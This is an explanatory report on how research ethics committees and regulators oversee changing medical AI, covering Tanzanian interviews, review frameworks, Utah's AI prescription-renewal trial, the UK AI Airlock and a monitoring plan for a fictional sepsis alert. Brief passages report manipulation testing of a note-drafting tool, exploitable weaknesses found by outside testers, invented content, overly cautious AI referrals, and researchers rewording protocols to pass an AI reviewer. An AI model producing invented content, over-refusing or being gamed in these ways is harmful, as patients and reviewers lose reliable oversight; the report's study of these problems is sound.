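Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026), in *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, interviewed 15 ethics committee members and 10 heads of committee offices in mainland Tanzania between October 2023 and June 2024. The interviewees came from 10 of the country's 17 registered committees. Fewer than 10 of the 17 consistently operate at full capacity.

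Ten of the 15 committee members interviewed had served for more than five years, but only one was an information technologist, compared with five doctors and three lawyers. The office heads said that their standard procedures did not cover AI, that most training concerned conventional clinical trials, and that they had no systems to check AI data sets. One said that the office could check whether forms were complete, but that assessing an algorithm's fairness or bias was "beyond our current capacity".

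In the published summaries of the interviews, most complaints specifically about AI come from the office heads. The members' answers mostly concern money, workload, expertise and follow-up, which would be problems without AI too. Perhaps the members had seen few AI studies, or did not recognise what was missing from their reviews. Haule and colleagues chose participants for their involvement in ethics review and partly for their availability, so the interviews help explain how committees struggle but cannot be used to estimate what share of them do.

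Other studies suggest that AI adds to existing gaps in committees' knowledge. In *COVID-19 and ethics in action*, a survey of African committees during the pandemic, 40 of about 50 members asked for training in topics such as weighing risks against benefits. Only half correctly answered a question about who may sign a consent form. *Health Research Ethics in Southern Africa* describes committees there with too many physicians and scientists and too few ethicists, lawyers and lay members. Adding a data scientist would help such a committee judge an algorithm, but it would still need someone to point out when a consent form makes no sense to patients.

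WHO considers ethics committees' lack of AI expertise a worldwide problem. Committees at universities that invest heavily in AI are better placed to review it than government committees that rarely see it. Computer scientists may also make review harder by submitting protocols that describe the model's design in detail but include little about the patients.

Ethics training has been slow to cover AI. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* cites a 2017 review that listed 66 studies and 106 ethics courses, none with targeted training on AI in healthcare. That review is old, and WHO now offers online courses on the subject. But a course that teaches only general principles, such as fairness and transparency, leaves committee members unable to tell whether a particular study is fair.

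### Members who have no time

Many committee members are volunteers. Mozambique's national committee has 13 members and a chair, all unpaid, according to *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium*. They meet in person and work from paper copies, while the protocols they receive are growing in number and complexity. WHO warns that members without enough time may tick boxes instead of examining a study.

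Systems that change increase a committee's workload even if the number of new studies stays the same. Suppose a committee approves two AI studies a month, each lasting three years. After three years, 72 are running. If each has four updates a year that need an amendment, the committee receives 24 amendments a month, twelve times the number of new AI studies. A member who spends only an hour on each amendment will need three unpaid working days a month, although most of the changes are harmless.

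The Tanzanian interviews suggest that when resources are short, committees drop monitoring after approval first. One office head told Haule and colleagues that monitoring AI studies after approval was "nearly impossible with current resources". A committee in this position may promise continuing review in its approval letter but be unable to carry it out. This could be worse than making no promise, because the hospital may believe that someone is monitoring the study.

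### When committees in different countries disagree

A study in several countries normally needs ethics approval in each, and the committees can reach different decisions. For most studies, this causes delay and extra paperwork. A study of a changing system can also end up testing two different products if the committees' decisions differ.

Suppose researchers are testing the fictional sepsis alert in countries B and C, and the company releases a new version halfway through. The ethics committee in country B approves the new version because it gives fewer false alarms, while the committee in country C rejects it because it misses slightly more cases. Both decisions are reasonable, but hospitals in the two countries now use different versions, so the researchers can no longer tell whether a difference in results comes from the patients or the software.

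Committees can also make conflicting demands about data. One may require researchers to delete all records after a year, while another requires them to keep the records for testing later versions of the model. Each hospital can follow its own committee's rule, but researchers cannot retest a model trained on all the hospitals' records on the full set once some of those records are deleted.

A company doing research on social media can test a health chatbot on users in 40 countries without involving a hospital or university in most of them, so no local committee has an obvious claim to review the study. WHO considers review in every country unrealistic. It suggests that the first committee to review the study decide whether committees in other countries should take part, for example when the study poses more than minimal risk or when the company may later sell the product in those countries.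 This would save work, but it relies on a committee in one country to recognise risks in another.

### What AI literacy means for a committee

For an ethics committee, AI literacy is the ability to ask questions that could change its decision about an AI study, and to tell good answers from poor ones. Members do not need to know how to build a model, just as they do not need to know how to make a drug. WHO says they can make an ethical judgement without understanding how an algorithm works.

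Many guidelines help with the questions but not the answers. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* makes this criticism of the EU's scheme for checking the ethics of research, which lists concerns about AI without explaining how to evaluate what applicants say about them. For a trial of the sepsis alert, a literate committee would be able to tell these answers apart:

| Question | A useful answer | An answer that should worry the committee |
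|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Ten named hospitals, under agreements that the committee can read | "Publicly available sources" |
| How did you test the model? | On patients from hospitals that supplied no training data | "It was 95% accurate" |
| For whom does it fail more often? | Results for each group, with the number of patients | One figure for everybody |
| Which version will patients get? | Version 3.2, with a list of permitted changes and tests | "The latest version" |
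| When will you stop the trial? | After a set number of missed cases, counted by someone outside the company | "If concerns arise" |
| Where will the data go? | Named recipients and countries, with deletion dates | "All data will be anonymised" |

If 5% of patients have sepsis, software that never raises an alert is still 95% accurate. A committee member who knows this will ask for sensitivity and specificity instead of accuracy.

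Results for subgroups need similar care. Suppose the alert caught 80 of 100 septic patients in an earlier test, including 6 of the 10 who also had cancer. Its sensitivity was 80% overall and 60% for cancer patients, but with only ten cancer patients, the true figure for them could plausibly lie between 26% and 88%. The committee should not conclude from this that the alert fails these patients or that it works for them. It could ask for a larger test, or require the researchers to follow cancer patients more closely during the trial.

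A little statistics helps committee members most when they review stopping rules. Suppose the researchers propose to pause the trial if the alert misses at least 10 of the first 25 septic patients. If the alert's sensitivity is 80%, they have about a 2% chance of pausing by mistake. If the painkiller that hides fever has reduced sensitivity to 55%, they have about a 76% chance of pausing. Members don't need to do this calculation, but they should know to ask for both figures. If the committee thinks a 24% chance of missing such a serious fault is too high, it can ask for a stricter rule and accept more mistaken pauses.

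The questions about versions and data flows need no mathematics, and any careful lay member could ask them. Committees that cannot find an AI expert can therefore start with those questions straight away.

### The voices of 25 adolescents

WHO describes a study in which researchers wanted to find signs of depression and suicidal thoughts in the voices of adolescents. They planned to recruit 25 people aged 13 to 18 from a psychiatric clinic who had depression or a related disorder and were already in treatment. Each would read a neutral text aloud, recite about 20 sentences, talk with an interviewer for two minutes, and describe their day or another topic. A company would use machine learning to search the recordings for patterns, including patterns in sounds lasting a few hundredths of a second. The researchers proposed to anonymise the recordings before sending them to the company.

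The ethics committee asked what the study would produce and who would own the diagnostic tool. It asked what would happen to the recordings after training, who could use them and for how long, and whether the algorithm would retain anything that could identify a participant. It also asked about the terms of the collaboration, including whether the company could use the results freely even if it did not reuse the recordings.

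These are good questions about ownership and privacy, but none addresses whether the study could work. WHO adds several questions the committee could have asked about the evidence for the hypothesis, the sample size, the limits of the results, and whether adolescents in psychiatric treatment could freely consent and would understand the tool.

The question about scientific validity is the most serious. As WHO describes the study, every participant has a disorder. Without recordings of healthy adolescents, the researchers can compare patients with milder and more severe symptoms, but they cannot measure how often the software would wrongly flag a healthy person. In a school of 1,000 pupils, it might flag ten healthy pupils or 500. Even if it recognised all 25 patients, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 86%. Participants are also already in treatment, so the study cannot show that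 the software detects depression early.

A few minutes of speech from each person yields thousands of short sound segments, which can make the dataset seem large even though it comes from only 25 people. If the company trains the model on some of a girl's segments and tests it on others, the model may succeed by recognising her voice. A committee member who knows this would ask whether the company will test the model only on people whose voices it has never processed.

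The committee should also question the promise of anonymity. WHO says elsewhere in its report that voice samples cannot be de-identified, and a teenager who describes her day may mention her school or a friend. Removing the link between recordings and names also means that if the company finds signs that a participant is suicidal, it cannot tell the clinic whom to help. The clinic could solve this by keeping a key to the codes, but then the recordings would not be anonymous. The committee should have the researchers decide beforehand whether anyone will act on such a finding, and whether such an early result would be reliable enough to act on.

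Neither the committee's questions nor WHO's additions cover changes after the study. The researchers planned to measure voice frequency, which determines pitch, but many boys' voices break during these years. A model that works on a boy of 13 may therefore fail on him at 15, even if the model hasn't been updated. The company may also retrain the model on adults, adapt it to cheap phone microphones, or sell it to schools or insurers instead of clinics.

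The ethics committee could ask what may change after the study and who has to agree, then set conditions for those changes. The researchers could promise to test the tool again on older and younger adolescents, and the contract could require a new ethics review before the company uses the voice recordings for a different purpose. The committee could not control every later product, but it could prevent some of them from using the participants' recordings.

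### Frameworks for deciding what to review

MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) offers US review boards a sequence of seven questions. The centre, which works on the conduct of international clinical trials, developed it with WCG, a company that sells ethics review. A reviewer who applies the framework to the sepsis alert would go through these steps:

1. Is the activity research? Yes, because the trial is meant to produce knowledge that holds elsewhere.
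2. Does it involve living people or their identifiable data? Yes.
3. Does AI help to run the study, or is it the intervention? It is the intervention.
4. What do the researchers know about the algorithm? If the protocol does not give its origin, intended use and validation, the reviewer asks for them.
5. Have the researchers analysed the risks? If not, the reviewer asks for this too.
6. Is the study exempt under US rules? No.
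7. Does it pose more than minimal risk? Probably, so the full board has to review it.

The first two steps help with mandate because they give researchers and reviewers a shared way to decide whether a project needs review. The fourth and fifth help with expertise because they specify what a reviewer should request. The sequence has some minor problems. Step 5 sends a study with more than minimal risk to the full board before anyone has checked whether it is exempt, and step 7 repeats the question about risk.

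The voice study does not fit the third step well, because the software does not help to run the study and nobody receives care based on it. The study belongs to the framework's discovery stage, in which developers explore data and build early versions. At this stage, reviewers concentrate on where the data came from, whether consent covers future uses, and whether someone could identify participants by combining data sets. In the translation stage that follows, developers test performance, and reviewers check the intended use and whether the study needs FDA permission. In the deployment stage, the system is used in practice.

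Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, also propose three stages, which match the review to a project's maturity and its possible effect on people. An early analysis of old records therefore does not get the same review as a trial on a ward. They argue that ordinary review suits AI poorly because development is iterative and the risk shifts from the participants to the larger population affected by the system's decisions.

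The MRCT Center credits an earlier paper by Eto and two co-authors for its three stages, and Eto was a member of the center's task force, so the similarity between the two frameworks is not independent evidence that the stages are right. Both frameworks also leave committees with a practical problem when a system returns to an earlier stage. If the company retrains the sepsis alert while hospitals are using it, the new version needs the tests of the translation stage even though the product is already deployed. A committee should decide beforehand which updates send a project back.

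WHO mentions a simpler option modelled on the EU's AI Act, in which committees sort studies into unacceptable, high, limited and no risk and concentrate on the first two. It also notes that a study with little risk to participants can still be bad science, and that others may build on its results. WHO suggests a quick review for low-risk studies, which keeps some of the workload the sorting was meant to remove.

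In their abstract, Eto and colleagues do not report a test of their model. In a fair test of any of these frameworks, researchers would give the same deliberately flawed protocols to committees with and without the framework, then record how many flaws each committee found and how long it took. A framework could make reviews more consistent and still lead committees to miss the same problem.

### Where the expertise could come from

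Each way of supplying expertise solves one problem and tends to create another:

| Source of expertise | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A trained member | Takes part in every discussion | Committee may depend on one person |
| Outside advisers | Committee can choose the right specialist | Delays and conflicts of interest |
| A specialist national committee | Sees enough AI studies to learn from them | Far from the hospital and its patients |
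| One lead committee for all sites | One decision on each version | One mistake affects every site |
| AI-assisted review | Fast and cheap | Can miss the most important risks |

India's national guideline favours expertise within the committee. According to *Artificial intelligence in neurology, ethics, recent guideline, and law*, committees that regularly deal with AI should include experts in AI and law, and all members should have continuing training in subjects such as machine learning. Without that training, a single expert can easily end up deciding alone, because a lawyer who doesn't know what specificity means is unlikely to challenge a data scientist who says a model is sound.

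Tanzanian committees often rely on outside advisers. The office heads told Haule and colleagues that coordinating these advisers created more work and that AI protocols piled up when the advisers were unavailable. In a small country, the best adviser may also work with the researchers who submitted the study.

For countries with little AI research, WHO suggests a national specialist committee, or a regional one shared with neighbouring countries. New Zealand has a similar national group within its public health system, though it is not an ethics committee. The group reviews requests to use the system's data for AI and proposals to introduce AI tools. Its members cover technical, data, legal, ethical, equity, Māori, consumer and clinical perspectives. An internal laboratory can test a tool's accuracy and bias on New Zealand data, so the group does not have to rely on the developer's claims.

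One of its cases shows why it needs this range of members. Assisted dying is legal in New Zealand for people who meet several conditions, including having a terminal illness likely to end their life within six months. Some people wondered whether AI could help identify patients who met this time limit. An algorithm appeared feasible and potentially accurate, and a purely technical review could have approved it on that basis. But the group also asked who would see the prediction and when, how it might affect others caring for the patient, and whether doctors would come to rely on it without noticing.

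Relying on one lead committee works best for studies in a single country. The United States requires this for most federally funded studies at several US sites. A single lead committee would prevent the split between versions in the earlier example, but sharing one across countries requires similar laws and a good deal of trust. A poorer country that always defers to a committee in a richer one may also never build its own expertise. Joint review, in which committees discuss the study together and then decide separately, is slower but avoids this.

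There is only weak evidence that any of these arrangements improves decisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* covers 38 articles, 14 of which had findings on ethical, legal or regulatory expertise. Many of these reported that members lacked expertise in ethics. One found that other members viewed bioethicists favourably and learned from them, but this does not show that they made better decisions, and the review does not concern AI. There are still good reasons to want an expert on the committee, but a country should not assume that appointing one solves the problem.

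### Using AI to review research

AI could also help committees with their workload. Mozambique's committee already uses it in administrative screening to find incomplete submissions and flag possible ethical risks before people review the study. WHO mentions other possible benefits, such as faster summaries of long protocols, fewer inconsistencies between committees, and reminders of how a committee decided similar cases.

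The parts of ethics review that most need an expert are harder to delegate to AI. WHO cites a test of four language models that were not designed for ethics review. With suitable prompts, they gave appropriate information about informed consent, but they did less well at judging whether a placebo group was suitable and at identifying risks to participants and ways to reduce them. Newer models may do better, but a committee should test the one it plans to use before assuming so.

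A missed risk is also more dangerous when the summary looks complete. A tired volunteer who reads a fluent two-page report on the voice study may not notice that it doesn't mention the missing healthy participants. Researchers could exploit this by running their protocol through the same model and rewording it until the output lists no concerns. If a committee member pastes a confidential protocol into a commercial chatbot, the chatbot's company may be able to store and use the text.

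A committee can reduce these risks by having members write down their own concerns before they see the model's output. It should also question the supplier as it would a researcher, asking how the supplier tested the model, which version the committee will get and where the protocols will be sent. A committee with few resources could sensibly start by using the model to check for missing documents, because a mistake there does little harm and a person can easily correct it.

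### Should committees judge effects on society?

A committee that understands AI may see risks beyond the study. In a case WHO describes, researchers planned to use DNA, facial scans and other data from 400 dead people to develop a model that reconstructs a face from DNA, for use in anthropology and forensic work. The committee asked whether there were legal or ethical barriers to using material from the dead, what else the algorithm might do, and whether anyone planned to sell it.

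The dead participants cannot be harmed in the usual sense, and US rules on human research cover only living people. The greatest risk may be to someone who has nothing to do with the study, such as a man the police arrest because he resembles a reconstructed face. People disagree about whether an ethics committee should consider risks to people like him.

In the United States, a federal rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), largely determines what review boards can consider. They must weigh participants' risks against their benefits and the importance of the knowledge gained, but should leave out long-range effects, such as effects on public policy.

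There are good reasons for this limit. A board of doctors, scientists and a few lay people has no special ability to predict how a technology will affect society, and nobody elected it to decide. If it could reject a study because the results might lead to a policy it disliked, researchers would find it hard to study abortion, drug use or immigration. Predictions about AI are also often wrong, so a board could block a useful tool because of a harm that never occurs. Reviewing distant effects would also leave the board less time for the participants.

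The rule is lopsided, however, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, which often depends on how people later use it, but not the harm that the same use may cause. Researchers can say that a voice test might one day prevent suicides, but the board has to ignore the possibility of insurers using it to turn people away.

AI also makes some of these effects less distant, because a company can sell a product soon after the study, sometimes to the communities that took part. Harm to a patient who receives a faulty version six months after the trial is much easier to predict than the effect of a sociology study on immigration law. Committees outside the United States may have more freedom to consider such effects. Under the CIOMS guidelines, for example, a committee deciding whether to waive consent for the reuse of old data considers risks to the participants'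 group.

WHO says that committees may be badly placed to judge broad effects such as doctors' loss of skill or AI's use of energy and water, and that policy-makers should consider them. Yet it also suggests that committees could require researchers to assess effects on equity and the environment. A volunteer in Maputo or Dar es Salaam would then receive an estimate of a data centre's water use, with no way to check it and no obvious decision to base on it.

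Committees could more realistically consider only the harms that are reasonably likely if people use the tool for the purpose the study is designed to support, especially harms to people like the participants. For the voice study, this would include false alarms among healthy teenagers, but not AI's effect on psychiatrists' jobs. US boards could count such later harms as research risks only if the rule changed. They can already ask how researchers will protect participants during the study and whether the results could be valid.

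### Sharing the work with other bodies

WHO wants other bodies to take on part of the task. Data access committees, which decide who may use a data set, can examine studies that are exempt from ethics review. For example, a hospital could refuse to release records for the sepsis alert until the company explained how it would test the model on cancer patients. But these committees have no widely accepted framework. They exist mainly to enable data sharing, and WHO notes that they too can overlook harm to groups.

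Funders can act earlier, because researchers need their money before they can begin. WHO cites Stanford University, which added an ethics and society review to its grant process. Researchers describe possible harms to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel responds before they receive the money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered questions about the process said it had influenced the design of their project. This is better evidence than exists for most alternatives, but it relies on researchers' own reports and does not measure whether the changes made anyone safer.

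Device regulators have more power than ethics committees because they can refuse to let a company sell a product. WHO suggests that regulators check whether researchers dealt with a committee's concerns. They can do this only if they receive those concerns, perhaps as a short attachment to the company's application. But many countries have no regulator able to assess AI, and regulators have no authority over tools that fall outside device law.

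Scientific journals can require proof of ethics review and reject studies that lack it. But they act after the research is over, when participants have already taken the risk, and researchers can still publish a rejected study as a preprint.

Even together, these bodies would not review all research. A company that owns its data, pays for its own research, publishes nothing and sells a tool that is not a medical device needs no approval from a data access committee, funder, journal or device regulator, and it may not need ethics approval either. WHO suggests that governments change data protection laws to require ethics review of research that uses non-anonymised health data, including research by companies. This change would have covered the records that the Royal Free gave to DeepMind if the law also prevented the parties from avoiding review by calling the work direct care. It would not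 cover a company that trains its model on anonymised records.

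## Adaptive oversight and what it would contain

Most checks on the fictional sepsis alert happen once, or only when somebody complains. Under adaptive oversight, conditions tighten or loosen as evidence about the system comes in, following rules fixed in advance. For example, in the first year doctors might check one in five patients without an alert. After a good year they would check one in ten, and if the alert began to miss too many cases they would check everyone for a month.

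Adaptive oversight may start out stricter than ordinary approval, because the company can earn lighter duties later. This distinguishes it from light regulation, in which a company has fewer duties throughout. It also differs from repeated full review, in which a regulator or committee re-examines the whole product every year, even if nothing has happened. Adaptive oversight can apply to locked models as well as continuously learning ones, because the rules around a locked model can also change.

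A working scheme needs six parts:

- Conditions fixed in advance: what the company may do now, and what it may do after a good or a bad result.
- Evidence that triggers a change: a named measurement, a limit, and somebody whose job is to measure it.
- A body with power to act: one that can stop an update, restrict use or switch the software off. A panel that can only write letters is not enough.
- A deadline: the date by which that body must decide.
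- A fallback: the care patients get until then, and what follows if nobody decides.
- A public record: every trigger, decision and version, so that outsiders can check whether the body followed its own rules.

A predetermined change control plan supplies the first two parts for updates, but it names nobody who must act when sensitivity falls and no update is ready. Four real or proposed arrangements go further in some respects:

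| Arrangement | What adapts | Who decides | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's prescription trial | How many renewals physicians check | A state office | A small number of renewals, judged mostly by the company's own physicians |
| AI Airlock | The regulator's guidance | The UK device regulator | Companies' tests of their own products |
| Dynamic deployment trial | The software, during the study | Researchers, under rules that an ethics committee has approved | Whatever the particular trial finds |
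| Co-Lifecycle Governance | Checks, updates and permitted use | Company, hospital, clinicians and regulator together | None, because it is only a proposal |

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, a US company, runs an AI service that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. The service can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or supply controlled drugs. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the state rules that blocked the service, and that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

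The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces physician review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after it is made. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

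The company moves from one phase to the next after a set number of patients, so the arrangement is less adaptive than it looks. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Under these terms, a system that physicians agreed with 70% of the time would get through the first phase as fast as one they agreed with 99% of the time. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and can impose further safeguards, but it has no rule for when to do either.

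Even the number of checks is uncertain. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first phase at 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar figure. The medicines fall into at least nine classes, which would mean at least 2,250 advance checks instead of 250. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample, not all 1,000 patients. The director of the state office can amend the plan in writing, so the conditions may have changed legitimately, but a patient or pharmacist should be able to look up which version applies.

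In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company prefers a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians thought it was. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 91% figure is fairer, although the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered and could not judge what it had failed to ask.

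The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state office welcomes this caution in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Journalists later obtained data for January to September. Nonalgorithmic cites 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% (3 divided by 600). The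 company also learns of harm only if a patient, doctor or pharmacist reports it.

The trial has rightly moved slowly. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in the first phase after seven months. The agreed 12 months, counted from the signatures, ended in October 2026, and the company could request one extension of up to 12 more months.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and recommended immediate suspension. In its reply, the state noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). The state did not suspend the trial, but it has since set up a working group with the board and begun an independent review. According to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, it also removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeat, from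 the list after safety complaints. The state therefore tightened the conditions because people complained, not because a measurement crossed a limit.

Utah approved three more medical AI trials in October 2026, with a changed design. According to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA à examiner*, the companies need the regulators' written consent before each later phase, so treating enough patients is no longer sufficient to move on. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state is also adding independent evaluators. In the new trial of prescription renewals, the company will start with lower-risk drugs. These changes address the main faults of the Doctronic agreement, but none of the three trials had begun when the state approved them, so they have yet to produce any evidence.

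### The AI Airlock

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies and officials test how existing rules apply to AI devices. The rules may change as a result. The MHRA stresses that selection for the programme is not regulatory approval, so it does not give a company permission to sell anything.

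MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications and studied between April 2025 and March 2026. One was TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. Its maker tested a safeguard meant to keep the software within its intended purpose. The safeguard worked well when testers tried to manipulate the software, but it had no significant effect in real clinics, where nobody was trying to manipulate it. About 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the intended purpose when no safeguards were active, compared with about 20% when they were. The improvement presumably came mostly from a second safeguard, which removes invented content.

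The same product had a measured precision of 0.989, so a doctor who checks its output will find very few errors and may stop looking closely. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on human review, and MHRA therefore treats human oversight as something that can weaken over time. Workshop participants suggested tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit.

Another participant, NHS England, came closest to covering the six parts. Its tool summarises patients' records at discharge. The team uses the same measurements, including the rate of invented statements, to detect a decline and to decide whether a planned change may go ahead. A change stops if a result misses its limit, and a person has to sign off every change. The team found that automatic scoring by another language model was not enough on its own. Doctronic's plan in Utah includes such scoring for every patient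 interaction, which makes the physicians' checks more important.

The MHRA concluded that limits should reflect clinical importance, not just statistical significance. This is hard to apply to Eye2Gene, software that helps identify rare inherited eye diseases. Few patients have these diseases, and genetic tests are often inconclusive, so the company may have no confirmed diagnoses to compare with the software's output.

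These findings are useful for writing rules but are weak evidence that any product is safe. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies carried out all the testing and analysis. An independent evaluation found that participants valued the programme, but it did not measure effects on patients. Participants most often asked for clearer guidance. Draft UK regulations from 2026 would introduce formal change control plans, but not for the lowest-risk class of devices, where nobody checks the stated intended purpose before sale.

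### Trials of software that changes during the study

In a dynamic deployment trial, researchers test software while it is in use and being updated. The protocol sets the rules for updating, and the researchers keep measuring patients' outcomes under each version. The ethics committee approves the rules, and a safety board can stop the trial.

The main difficulty is separating a better version from a better season. Suppose version 1 of the sepsis alert runs in winter and version 2 in summer, and researchers randomly assign some wards to work without any alert throughout:

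| | Deaths among septic patients with the alert | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, version 1 | 20% | 22% |
| Summer, version 2 | 15% | 17% |

Each version of the alert saved two lives per 100 septic patients compared with wards without it, so the update added nothing. Comparing only the two versions would suggest that the update saved five lives per 100, because deaths fell by five percentage points between the two periods on wards both with and without the alert. Every version therefore needs a comparison group from the same period. Even then, a change in staff coaching at the same time can make the result hard to interpret, as in the first AI Consult study in Nairobi.

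Frequent updates also reduce statistical power. With patients split equally among four versions, the confidence interval for each is twice as wide as it would be for a single version. Testing each version separately makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance.

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing the alert and its updating process together, as one treatment. They would then learn whether a hospital with a maintained alert does better than one without. But the result would hold only while the company kept up the same maintenance. A hospital that bought the last version and never updated it would be using something the trial had not tested.

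### Co-Lifecycle Governance

*Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* proposes four continuing tasks: validating the system, managing its updates, monitoring it for signs of trouble, and assigning responsibility. Its most useful idea is to separate monitoring from validation. Monitoring is constant, takes few resources, and relies on signals such as the number of alerts. Validation is slower and needs confirmed diagnoses, so it starts on a fixed schedule or when a signal crosses a limit.

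In the article's sepsis example, clinicians in an intensive care unit see fewer alerts, and monitoring shows that predicted risks have become less accurate for some groups. The hospital checks recent records, and the company recalibrates the model under a plan agreed beforehand. If that fails, the hospital can restrict use, revert to an earlier version or retire the system. The authors acknowledge that reverting can itself be dangerous, because record systems may depend on the new version and staff may have adapted to it.

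The proposal gives no numerical limits or deadlines, and it does not specify who makes the final decision if the hospital and company disagree. It assigns duties to developers, institutions, clinicians and regulators but none to ethics committees. It is an opinion article, and nobody has tested the scheme. Two of its authors work for a company that manages clinical trial data, one as its founder and chief executive, although they state that they do not promote any product.

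### A complete plan for the sepsis alert

The plan below fills these gaps for the fictional alert. It assumes that the current version also uses a rented language model to read nurses' notes. All thresholds and deadlines are illustrative; a real plan would have to justify each one.

| Event | Trigger | Who is told | Who decides | Deadline | What happens to patients meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
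| Falling sensitivity | The cumulative sum chart of missed cases reaches 30 | Ward staff and company the same day; regulator within 10 days | The hospital's medical director | 2 days for interim measures, 30 for a repair, restriction or switch-off | The alert stays on with a warning, and nurses add a paper score every shift |
| Subgroup gap | Sensitivity for one group is 15 percentage points below the rest, over at least 50 cases | All hospitals and the regulator within 5 days | Regulator | 30 days | Nurses use the paper score for everyone in that group |
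| Retraining | A new version is ready for release | All hospitals, with test results, 30 days before release | Company if every test is passed, otherwise regulator | Before release | The old version stays in use |
| Replacement of the underlying model | The supplier announces a change, or answers to 200 stored test notes shift | Regulator and hospitals within 5 days | Regulator | 60 days before the old model ends; at once if it has already changed | The alert uses measurements only, as in the earlier authorised version, if the old model is unavailable |
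| New data destination | Any new recipient, country or type of data | The hospital's data protection officer 60 days ahead; the ethics committee if a study is running | Hospital, plus the data protection authority where the law requires it | Before the first transfer | Nothing goes to the new destination, and the alert runs as before |
| Change of intended use | The company plans to sell the alert for newborns, or more than 1% of scores are for patients under 18 | Regulator; ethics committee if there is to be a study | Regulator for sale, ethics committee for a study | 1 day to block use outside the authorised group; no new use before a decision | Newborns receive ordinary care without the alert |

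The painkiller that hides fever shows what the first row can achieve. With sensitivity at 55%, the chart's total rises by an average of 0.8 points per sepsis case and reaches 30 after about 38 cases. The hospital in country B sees that many in a little over three weeks, and in that time the alert misses about ten more patients than it should. The number of extra missed patients rises to about 22 if doctors need a month to settle each diagnosis. With no plan, it would be 75 over a six-month wait for a new version. The plan gets a paper score to the ward within two days, though it does not speed up the regulator's review of a repaired model.

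A single hospital might take ten months to see 50 septic patients with cancer, so the second row depends on pooled results. With so few cases, a single hospital would not detect the gap, so the regulator makes the decision.

If a deadline passes without a decision, updates, new data destinations and new uses should count as refused. A missed deadline should not automatically switch off an alert that still catches 55 of 100 septic patients. Instead, the company could lose the right to install the alert at more hospitals until somebody decides, which puts pressure on the company while the ward keeps using the alert.

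The plan also needs a way to reduce oversight. After 12 months without a trigger, doctors could review one in ten of the patients who had no alert, instead of one in five, though the next fault would then take longer to confirm. Any confirmed fault would restore the one-in-five rate for six months.

### When everyone thinks somebody else is acting

Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls six months after its trial, and there is no such plan. Four bodies could each have a reason to do nothing:

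| Body | What it assumes | Why that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | The regulator took over when the trial ended | The tool may fall outside device law |
| Regulator | The company will report a decline | The company may not know which patients had sepsis |
| Hospital | The company will notice, because it receives the monthly logs | The logs may arrive without confirmed diagnoses |
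| Company | The hospital will complain if something is wrong | Nurses notice false alarms more readily than missed cases |

Each of these assumptions is reasonable. Utah officials have had to work around a similar gap. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the FDA considered the prescription trial outside its purview. The head of Utah's AI office said the state would handle its own side and "the FDA is going to figure out what it's going to figure out". The licensing board, which has the medical expertise, was not consulted beforehand.

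The remedy takes little effort. Each row of a plan should name one decision-maker and a deputy. When a trial ends, the ethics committee should send its unresolved concerns to the hospital and the regulator, and one of them should accept responsibility in writing. If neither does, the committee at least knows before it closes the file that nobody is monitoring those concerns.

### Objections and replies

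Fixed rules are predictable, so a company can plan its spending around what it must prove, and a hospital can train staff once. Adaptive oversight can keep most of this advantage, because everyone knows in advance which result leads to which condition. Discretion makes a scheme unpredictable. A company in Utah can satisfy every benchmark and still lose its permission at any time, so its agreement is unpredictable in a way that the plan for the alert is not.

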